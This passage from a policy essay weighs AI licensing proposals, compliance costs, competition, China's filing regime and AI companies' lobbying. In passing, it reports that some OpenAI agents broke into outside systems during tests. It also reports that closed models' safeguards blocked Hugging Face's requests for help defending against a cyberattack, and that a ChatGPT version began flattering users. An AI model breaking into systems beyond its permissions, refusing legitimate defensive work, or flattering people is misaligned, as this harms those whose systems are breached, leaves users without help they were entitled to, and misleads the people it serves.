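The waiting period is also close to a licence. If the agency does not respond, the wait ends and the developer may proceed. But if the agency can extend the wait as often as it likes, it can withhold permission indefinitely without ever refusing it. Even without extensions, a developer that produced a new generation every six months would spend between a third and a half of that time waiting, though it could still sell the new model. Anthropic is trying out its own 14-day wait, which Infocom notes is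 shorter than the one Amodei wants in law.

### Approval regulation

Drug licensing is an example of what scholars call approval regulation. A company must run experiments on its product, and an agency uses the results to decide whether to allow it. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed such an agency for the most dangerous algorithms. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023.

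An AI developer might need approval at two points. The first would be before a large training run, based on the developer's security and on tests of smaller models. The second would be before release, based on tests of the finished model. Officials would decide in advance which tests the developer had to run, as the FDA does with clinical trials. The developer would have a strong reason to produce good evidence, because it could not sell the model without it. If officials instead needed evidence of danger before they could stop a model, a developer might prefer not to look too hard for dangers.

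In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying drug regulation would work badly for frontier AI. A frontier model is hard to define as a product, because its developer can keep changing it after release and other companies build their own products on it. Regulators may also not know which harms to test for, whereas a drug trial measures how often a known type of harm occurs. And nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, while drug regulators can usually withdraw a harmful pill.

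Not all of these objections favor lighter rules. If nobody can undo a release, that is a reason to decide beforehand whether to allow it. But if the tests are poor, an approval proves little, and the developer still bears the full cost and delay. Carpenter and Ezell suggested that governments first learn from milder rules and improve the tests.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most restrictive system in September 2026. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, a company would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and approval for each advanced model before release. It would also have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities.

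A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the standards. Development of the most advanced systems would stop until it had done so, and inaction by the department would prolong the halt for leading companies as well as newcomers. Casar said nobody would take away people's ChatGPT, which implies that existing products would stay on sale in the meantime.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". If officials interpret "broad" loosely, some models already on sale might qualify.

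The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It was still in committee when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described it this autumn.

| Law or proposal | Strongest power over a model | Coverage | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
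|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | Same as California | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Power to stop | Fullest duties above 10^25 operations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger | In force |
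| FRONTIER Act | Power to stop | Over 10^26 operations, in three tiers | $10 million a day, and ten years in prison | Not enacted |
| Anthropic's June framework | Power to stop | Over 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research | A share of worldwide revenue | Company proposal |
| Sanders bill | Licence to develop | Advanced AI, with superintelligence banned outright | Loss of charter, and 20 years in prison | Not enacted |

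### Whether licensing a model restrains speech

Some opponents of licensing say it would be censorship. In seventeenth-century England, a printer needed official approval to publish a book, and the Stationers' Company, a London guild, controlled most of the presses. The system both suppressed opinions and protected a monopoly until Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695. American courts have since been especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

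The argument holds only if AI models or their output count as speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the US Constitution protects much of what a model writes. They reasoned that the model has no rights of its own, but its users have a right to receive information and to use tools to express themselves.

Opponents can also cite the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. The government treated publication on the internet as an export that required a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for a decision. The ruling has limited force, since the full court withdrew it for a rehearing and the government then relaxed its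 rules.

Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than Bernstein's program, because programmers read source code to learn from each other, while hardly anyone can read billions of numerical parameters. In 2001 another appeals court upheld a ban on posting code that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the code did and not at any idea it expressed. A rule against releasing a model that can run a cyberattack might survive on the same reasoning, but a rule against models that spread "misinformation" almost certainly would not. Courts have not settled the matter. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

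If courts treated release as speech, the details of a licence would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films in advance only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to stop a film and carried the burden of proof. Anthropic's leaked draft came closest to these requirements, since the government would have had to persuade a court. Under the Sanders bill, a model would stay off the market for as long as its application went unanswered.

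Milder rules can raise the same objection, because the US Constitution also limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A developer could similarly challenge a law that made it publish its opinions about the dangers of its models, though a duty to report test results would be easier to defend.

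## Whether AI licensing would entrench incumbents, premise by premise

Whatever courts decide about speech, Sacks's complaint is an economic one, that AI rules would protect large laboratories from start-ups. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The rules reach the firms that are likely to enter the market.
2. The cost or delay is large for those firms.
3. Without the rules, those firms would enter.
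4. Exemptions for small firms will not last.
5. The lost competition outweighs the safety gained.

The first four premises, if true, would show that a law entrenches incumbents. Rejecting the law for that reason also requires the fifth, because a law can reduce competition and still be worth having.

### Which entrants the rules would reach

European rules cover smaller models than American rules do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU's computing threshold is lower and that the EU can also designate smaller models if they pose a systemic risk. A newcomer could therefore face the fullest European duties without building one of the world's largest models.

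American laws and bills exempt small companies from most duties, but a serious challenger would not stay small. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections that a frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, and puts a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion. Building one such model could put a newcomer over the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test for a "large" developer. Under the revenue test, it would have more time, because a laboratory that spends billions before it sells much stays in the lowest tier.

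Some likely entrants are already huge. Amazon, for example, released a downloadable model called Ergo in December 2026. The bill counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so Amazon already meets the revenue tests and would reach the top tier once its AI spending came to $10 billion over three years. It could easily pay an auditor.

Start-ups that adapt other companies' models are a less certain case. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives counts the computing used to train the original model plus whatever a developer uses to modify it. On one reading, a start-up that spent a few thousand dollars adapting a very large downloadable model would become a frontier developer. The sponsors probably did not intend this, but a cautious start-up might pay a lawyer to check whether the bill covers it.

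### What compliance would cost

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from The Future Society, a non-profit, estimates in detail the cost of complying with the strictest version of the EU's rules then under negotiation for large general-purpose models. It assumes that for each model a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

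| Training compute (operations) | Investment in the model | Added compliance cost | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| About 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The largest model requires 33 times as much investment as the smallest, but its compliance cost is only about 70% higher. Most of the compliance cost is therefore fixed, and as a share of investment it is about 19 times as high for the smallest model as for the largest. Even for the smallest model, however, it is little more than 1% of investment.

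The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, counts the full price of the chips as part of a model's cost, although a developer can reuse them for later models. This makes compliance look like a smaller share of the total. OpenAI reportedly spent a little over $100 million on training GPT-4, and compliance would cost about 1% of that.

Some estimates are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's cost, and reach €400,000 for some systems. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats both figures and explains that developers must pay to understand the law and then to build its requirements into their products. But the 17% estimate dates from 2021, before the EU added its rules for general-purpose models, and it concerns individual systems, such as software that screens job applicants.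 Spending €400,000 on compliance could ruin a start-up that sells one such product, but it would be a negligible expense for a frontier developer.

A thorough audit would probably cost more than the €100,000 to €410,000 per model that The Future Society allowed for outside evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders with deep access to confidential information judge a company's systems and practices against standards and check whether its safety claims are true. Such audits are too new to have a standard price.

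Suppose, for illustration, that audits and other duties cost every developer $10 million a year. Over three years, that is 3% of a $1 billion budget and 0.3% of a $10 billion budget, which puts the smaller developer at a modest disadvantage. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months, and at that rate it falls by 3% in about ten days. A developer with a budget of only $100 million over the three years would spend 30% of it on compliance, so it matters a great deal whether the law exempts developers of that size.

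Competition among assessors might keep their prices down. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the FRONTIER Act, expects developers to avoid any assessor known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. Developers might also avoid strict assessors. The bill's main protection against this is that an assessor can lose its licence for poor work.

### What delay would cost

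Waiting for a license can cost a developer more than complying with its terms. A developer that spends $1 billion over three years spends about $28 million a month, nearly three times the illustrative $10 million a year for compliance. That monthly figure is an upper limit on the spending wasted by a month's delay, because staff can start on the next model while they wait. But delay also reduces revenue, since a model that rivals will match in four months loses a quarter of its most profitable period for each month it is delayed.

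Rivals at the frontier are often only months apart. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1 on its release, 64 days after Anthropic released Fable.

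If every developer had to wait 30 days for approval, the gap between leader and follower would still be 64 days. If only the follower had to wait, perhaps because officials dealt first with companies they knew, the gap would grow to 94 days. If only the most capable models needed approval, so that only the leader waited, the gap would shrink to 34 days. A delay therefore entrenches the leaders only if it is longer for their challengers, or if the challengers run out of money while they wait.

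The FRONTIER Act does not normally impose a wait, because a developer may publish the required report on the day it releases the model. The objection about delay is much stronger against the Sanders bill, which requires approval.

### Whether firms would enter without the rules

Some legal scholars think high costs would concentrate the industry with or without licensing. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI has features of a natural monopoly. A model is expensive to train but cheap to run, so the cost per question falls as a company gains customers. Those customers also supply data that improves the model, which attracts more customers. If this is right, licensing would keep out few firms that could otherwise have survived. Narechania and Sitaraman want more government involvement, which might include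 price regulation or a public competitor.

Goldstein and Salib reply that a fixed cost deters entry only if it is large compared with the market. They compare a rough estimate of $1 billion to train GPT-5 with OpenAI's annual revenue of more than $10 billion. They also think customer data matters less than it did, because developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. Training too much on what users like can also do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of ChatGPT began to flatter people.

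The industry's history partly supports the view that newcomers can overtake incumbents. In 2017 Google had money, computers and the newly invented transformer, the design behind modern language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it. But both needed large investments from established technology companies, and the cost of entry has risen since. A start-up would now have to compete with OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget.

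Estimates of how many companies are at the frontier depend on how one defines the frontier. Goldstein and Salib count about four that have had a plausible claim to the best model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American firms building frontier systems at five to ten.

Competition just behind the leaders is lively. By Raschka's measure, open-weight models have mostly trailed by two to six months at release. The gap was 71 days for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found a similar gap of 4.4 months when it compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

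These followers have helped push prices down. Mozilla found that running a model about as good as GPT-4 cost $20 per million tokens (small units of text) three years ago and costs about $0.40 now, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, gives them much of the credit. Prices have also fallen at the frontier, where OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that followed.

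The followers have taken less of the leaders' income. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, closed providers collected 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025, although eight of the ten most heavily used models there in August 2026 were open-weight. The largest open models also need more hardware than most companies own, and the best one that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leader on a common index.

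The premise that firms would enter the market without licensing rules is well supported for near-frontier models but doubtful for the frontier, so rules that burden the close followers would harm competition most. Most of those followers are Chinese. In July 2026 the White House hinted that it might forbid American companies to use Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Such a ban would probably protect the American leaders far more than an audit requirement would.

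### Whether exemptions would last

A computing threshold that exempts small developers today may cover them later as computing gets cheaper. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour per chip, a month-long run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100 chips would cost about $144 million. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost $24 million after five years and $4 million after ten. By then, a threshold of 10^26 operations meant for the world's largest AI companies would also cover many smaller ones.

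Critics of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, made this objection. Ball and Ramakrishnan say legislators responded by adding a second condition, that the computing used to train a model had to cost at least $100 million. In the example, the cost of a run of 10^26 operations would drop below that figure after little more than a year.

The FRONTIER Act uses a different safeguard. Officials must review the thresholds at least every two years, considering cheaper computing, more efficient training and inflation, and may only raise them. The spending thresholds also become less of a burden on companies trying to catch up as training gets cheaper, because those companies are less likely to need to spend $1 billion. Inflation slowly has the opposite effect. At 3% a year, $1 billion would be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years.

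If officials never raised the computing threshold, only the lowest tier, which requires no yearly audit, would come to cover small firms. Threshold drift is therefore a weak objection to the FRONTIER Act, but a strong one to any law that relies on a fixed computing threshold alone.

Congress could still remove an exemption. After a disaster involving a small developer's model, voters might demand its removal, and larger companies would have no reason to object. But Trebbi and colleagues describe many small-firm exemptions in American rules, which suggests that legislators do not always give in to such pressure.

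Thresholds based on training compute can also miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding in 2024, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An efficient newcomer may therefore escape the rules while a less capable rival that used more compute falls under them.

It is also not always clear what to count toward the threshold. A training run may fail and restart from an earlier point, or a developer may use one model to generate training data for another. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies would have a reason to keep their totals just under the threshold, and that regulators might respond by auditing their training practices. A company below the threshold could then face much of the expense that the exemption was meant to spare it.

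### Open-weight developers

Licensing is poorly suited to open-weight developers because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could stop a developer from offering further downloads but would do little about existing copies.

A law requiring developers to be able to withdraw any model that proved dangerous would in effect forbid them to publish the weights of their most capable models. A duty to keep safeguards in place would have much the same effect, since users can strip safeguards from a model they run themselves. The FRONTIER Act contains no such general duty, but it lists the release of weights as a change to an existing model that can require a new risk assessment and public report.

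Open-weight developers may also have little income to pay for compliance, because anyone with enough chips can run their models without paying them. The research firm RedMonk, whose analysis @IT summarises, found that many lack a clear way to make money. Nvidia offers open models to help sell its chips, and Alibaba offers them to attract customers to its cloud service. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no comparable business to support them.

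However, $10 million a year would not put Moonshot or DeepSeek out of business. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) puts Moonshot's fundraising at about $2 billion and a reported round for DeepSeek at more than $7 billion. A university or charity that trained a very large model might have more difficulty, though the FRONTIER Act's revenue test would probably keep it in the lowest tier. Anthropic's June framework would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if it earned nothing.

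Some companies have become less open without any licensing law. Meta moved from its downloadable Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest model. RedMonk suggests that uncertain income may be part of the reason. If a licensing law passed now and more developers closed their models, it would be hard to tell how much of the change the law had caused.

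Because a release is permanent, the case for controlling it is also stronger, but open models can improve safety too. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, suffered a cyberattack, the safeguards in closed frontier models blocked its requests for help, so it defended itself with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model.

### China's filing system

China has had compulsory filing for generative AI since 2023, so it offers a test of the whole argument. Providers must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before offering people in mainland China a service that can influence public opinion. The service must also respect "core socialist values". Chinese officials call the process a filing, but it works much like a licence because providers cannot lawfully launch without it.

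The number of filed services has grown quickly. The table combines official figures from Cui (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

| End of | Filed services |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
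| April 2026 | 868 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

Another 955 applications that use an already filed model had completed a simpler local registration by the end of October. Chinese entrepreneurs founded 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, up 28% from a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026). Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai all compete near the frontier. This evidence refutes the claim that compulsory approval must leave a market to a handful of firms.

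The growth in filings does not show that approval does no harm. The regulator warns that the number of filings is not the number of models or companies, since one company may file several services. Nobody knows how many models or companies there would have been without the rule. Some of the growth may also come from stricter enforcement, because a national campaign that began in April 2026 made unfiled models a priority.

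China also differs from the United States in ways that help its developers. The government wants many AI companies and supports several of the leaders through a state fund of about $8 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their services in mainland China, so local firms face less foreign competition. The filing rules exempt research and any service that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so a developer can train a model before it deals with the regulator. The rules also mostly concern the content of models' output, and testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might take longer and cost more.

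China's experience provides some evidence about delay. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported that officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time from four months to two by giving companies individual guidance. Four months is about as long as the gap between the best open and closed models. The cut suggests that much of the delay came from how officials handled applications rather than from the requirement itself.

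A newer Chinese rule gives more reason to worry about incumbents. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. State media soon reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration required to publish models openly and license them abroad, according to udn's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. Leading companies had helped officials assess the proposal beforehand, and the published version reflected several of their concerns. A smaller company would have had less chance to shape the rule, though that does not prove favouritism.

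### Whether the lost competition outweighs the safety gained

A rule that entrenches incumbents may still be worth having if it reduces the risk of serious harm enough. Suppose it drives out one developer, and the resulting higher prices and slower progress cost society $10 billion a year. If the disaster it guards against would cost $1 trillion, the rule is worthwhile when it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by more than one percentage point. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the threshold falls to a tenth of a point. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

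China's filing system shows how a rule can cause delay without much assurance of safety. In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's police reported on inspections of AI companies whose models and services had already been filed or registered. More than 60% of the companies had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data, and over 200 services had not met network security requirements. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*, the bureau said that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe. If an American licence worked no better, it would not justify even a small loss of competition.

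Supporters of licensing reply that competition itself may be the hazard. Two developers, for example, might each have to decide whether to spend three months testing a model. If they make the same choice, they split a market worth 100. If only one skips the tests, it releases first and takes 80. Each untested release also does 5 in expected damage to each developer, and much more to the public.

| | The other tests | The other skips |
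|---|---|---|
| This developer tests | 50 | 15 |
| This developer skips | 75 | 40 |

Each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip them and earn 40 each, but each would have earned 50 if both had tested. A rule requiring both to test would leave them better off and the public safer.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race more fully and finds that adding more teams can increase the danger. The model assumes that the first team to succeed gains an enormous advantage. If followers catch up within months, as they do now, being first is worth less, and developers have less reason to cut corners to get there. But the assumption could still hold if a developer used AI to speed up its own research and pulled far ahead of the rest.

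Concentration has dangers of its own. If most people rely on two or three models, a flaw in one affects more users, and they have fewer alternatives. A small group of very rich companies can also organise more easily to influence its regulator, as Olson's theory predicts, and could weaken the safety rules that helped to entrench it. In the extreme case, one company or government could control abilities that nobody else could match.

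A rule's effect on competition depends largely on which competitors it removes. Goldstein and Salib think the AI industry's present structure may be close to ideal for innovation, because a few leaders earn enough to pay for the next advance and followers soon compete those profits away. On their account, the industry could lose one of several leaders without much harm, but losing the followers would let the leaders charge high prices for longer and give them less reason to improve.

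## What AI companies have asked for, and what it proves

Many critics of AI rules focus more on who is asking for the rules than on how they would affect competition. They reason that because OpenAI and Anthropic lead the industry and want regulation, it must be good for them. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* concludes that rules "calibrated to Anthropic's scale" are barriers to entry and do not protect the public.

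### The inference from motive

A company can gain from a rule for reasons other than keeping competitors out. The meat packers of 1906 wanted federal inspection partly to sell abroad. An AI company might want a law requiring audits because it would reassure customers, prevent a harsher law or replace many state laws with a single one. The company may also misjudge what a rule will do, and legislators may pass something other than what it requested. Critics therefore have to show that the company expects to gain from having fewer competitors, that this expectation is right, and that the law will do what the company asked for.

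Companies sometimes admit that rules favour them. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, who said in 2018 that a large company like his had the resources to follow more rules, which "might be harder for a smaller company getting started". But his company, now called Meta, has since paid for campaigns against state AI rules, so knowing that compliance costs favour large firms evidently did not make it want more regulation. Perhaps it saw less to gain from such rules in a market where it trails the leaders.

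The inference also fails in reverse. A company that opposes a safety rule usually expects to save money without it, but nobody thinks this shows that the rule is good.

A request for regulation is evidence of a self-serving motive only if a self-serving company would be more likely to make it than a worried one. In symbols:

odds after = odds before × P(request | protection) ÷ P(request | concern)

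A company that asks for regulation may mainly want fewer competitors, or it may mainly fear that AI will do harm. Its request is evidence of its motive only if one kind of company is more likely to make it than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks the two motives are equally likely, and that either kind of company would ask for audits with a probability of 60%. A request for audits then leaves the odds unchanged. Now suppose the company also asks for small rivals to be exempted. If a company that wants fewer competitors would do this with a probability of 20%, and a worried one with a probability of 60%, the chance that the company mainly wants fewer competitors falls to 25%.

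Most companies probably want both safety and commercial advantage, so the useful evidence comes from cases where these motives conflict. A company that sincerely fears AI should support a rule that burdens it more than its rivals, ask for much the same thing in private as in public, and not change its mind whenever its market position changes. It is reasonable to be especially suspicious when a company wants a provision that burdens its rivals and adds little safety.

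### The lobbying record

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended to a US Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. He also wanted lawmakers to leave room for small companies and open-source projects. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a much older incumbent, testified beside him and argued against a new agency.

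OpenAI wanted less regulation in Brussels. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had urged European officials the year before not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The text the European Parliament approved that month no longer contained the wording OpenAI had objected to. In May Altman had said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he took this back within days. The European rules would have applied to a product OpenAI was already selling, while an American licensing agency was only an idea. OpenAI may still have sincerely believed that the risk depends on how people use a system.

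Newcomers lobbied for weaker rules too. Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) described how the French start-up Mistral sought an exemption from the AI Act with the help of Cédric O, a former French minister. Other companies tried to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and raise its computing threshold.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety testing of frontier models and let the state's attorney general sue developers. According to the commentator jeanne-s, OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would endanger innovation. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, the owner of the AI company xAI, supported it. Anthropic, the company critics most often accuse of wanting heavy regulation, first asked legislators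 to drop a proposed new state agency and to limit enforcement before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes it requested, which made the bill less strict, and Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The two companies also differed over SB 53, the disclosure law that California passed in 2025. Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it. OpenAI (2025) wrote to him in August to warn against a patchwork of state rules and ask for harmonised ones. It proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI now lists SB 53 among the laws it supports, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

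Companies and their executives have also put money into elections. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mentions a campaign group that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back the group, which is called Leading the Future. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, but he was helping to fund a campaign against the sponsor of a law that OpenAI says it supports. Meta created separate groups. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

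OpenAI asked for more regulation in 2026, though usually together with limits on the states, and published a federal framework in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors the rules would depend on. After Congress stalled, the company lobbied state by state. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, called this plan "reverse federalism", according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, which requires outside audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that has often criticised OpenAI, said he was pleasantly surprised.

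On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. The rules would include common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release (The Next Web, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI also backed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors and one on screening for biological threats (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*).

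*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) connects the September request to worry that AI could speed up its own development, after some of OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems during tests. A frightened company would ask for rules at such a moment, but so would an embarrassed one that expected Congress to act anyway and hoped to influence the result.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill gives a rare chance to compare a company's private request with its public one. The draft was weaker than Anthropic's own June framework because it required imminent danger. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said that staff had shared the text with a few congressional offices and that it left out some of what Anthropic would like to see passed. He added that some members of Congress would not support a bill unless it limited regulation somewhere. The blogger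 thezvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill is stating what it wants, and that this one was too weak to justify overriding state law. Cimino's explanation is plausible, since lobbyists do compromise, but companies more often start by asking for too much. Either way, the draft is poor evidence that Anthropic was trying to impose heavy regulation on its rivals.

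### Studies of AI lobbying

Wei and colleagues tried to study the overall pattern of company influence on AI policy instead of single episodes. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with people who worked on AI policy in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

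Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, or steering officials towards certain problems and solutions. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9. Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another said developers were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, at least for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to figures Kahn reports.

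The interviews are good evidence about what informed people saw, but the number who mention a channel does not measure how well it works. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted some answers. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation. Without agreement on what the public interest requires, it is hard to show that policy has departed from it. Wei and colleagues say they do not claim that US AI policy has been captured.

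Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) is a work of argument, not measurement. According to the abstract reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Metcalf claims that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, describes the injustices that could follow and criticises several proposed remedies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites him for three features that make the industry vulnerable: fast innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. These are sound reasons for caution about any AI law, but they don't show whether companies will use their advantages to strengthen the rules against rivals or to weaken them for everybody.

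Birhane and colleagues listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology and playing the victim. Two researchers independently labelled each of 100 news articles, discussed their disagreements, and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The articles came from two sources, which gave rather different results.

| | Articles shared among researchers | Reuters articles |
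|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances found | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with officials or staff changing sides | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no capture mechanism | 0 | 11 |

The researchers collected the first group of articles because they concerned capture, so its high figures are unsurprising. The Reuters articles came from a systematic search around AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act between October 2023 and March 2025. Before discussion, the two readers chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no label in common for 35. People can evidently disagree a lot about whether a news report describes one of these mechanisms.

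Many of the mechanisms would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires a shift in policy against the public interest. Lobbying may fail, and a company that breaks copyright law has not changed the law. Birhane and colleagues call the study descriptive and make no claim about what caused any regulation. But the arguments they met most often were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape, which suggests pressure for weaker rules.

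That matches what the experts feared in 2024. But the interviews and the Reuters articles predate the detailed proposals for compulsory testing and audits that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026, so the studies cannot show what the companies want from those proposals.

### The dispute between Sacks and Amodei

Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and acknowledged that his firm had invested in it. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, so neither man was neutral. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that harming them would make no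 sense. This is a good answer for companies that build products on Anthropic's models, but it doesn't address companies that want to replace those models.

When the argument resumed in August 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller competitors. He said that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost, and that the tests Anthropic favours are stricter for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

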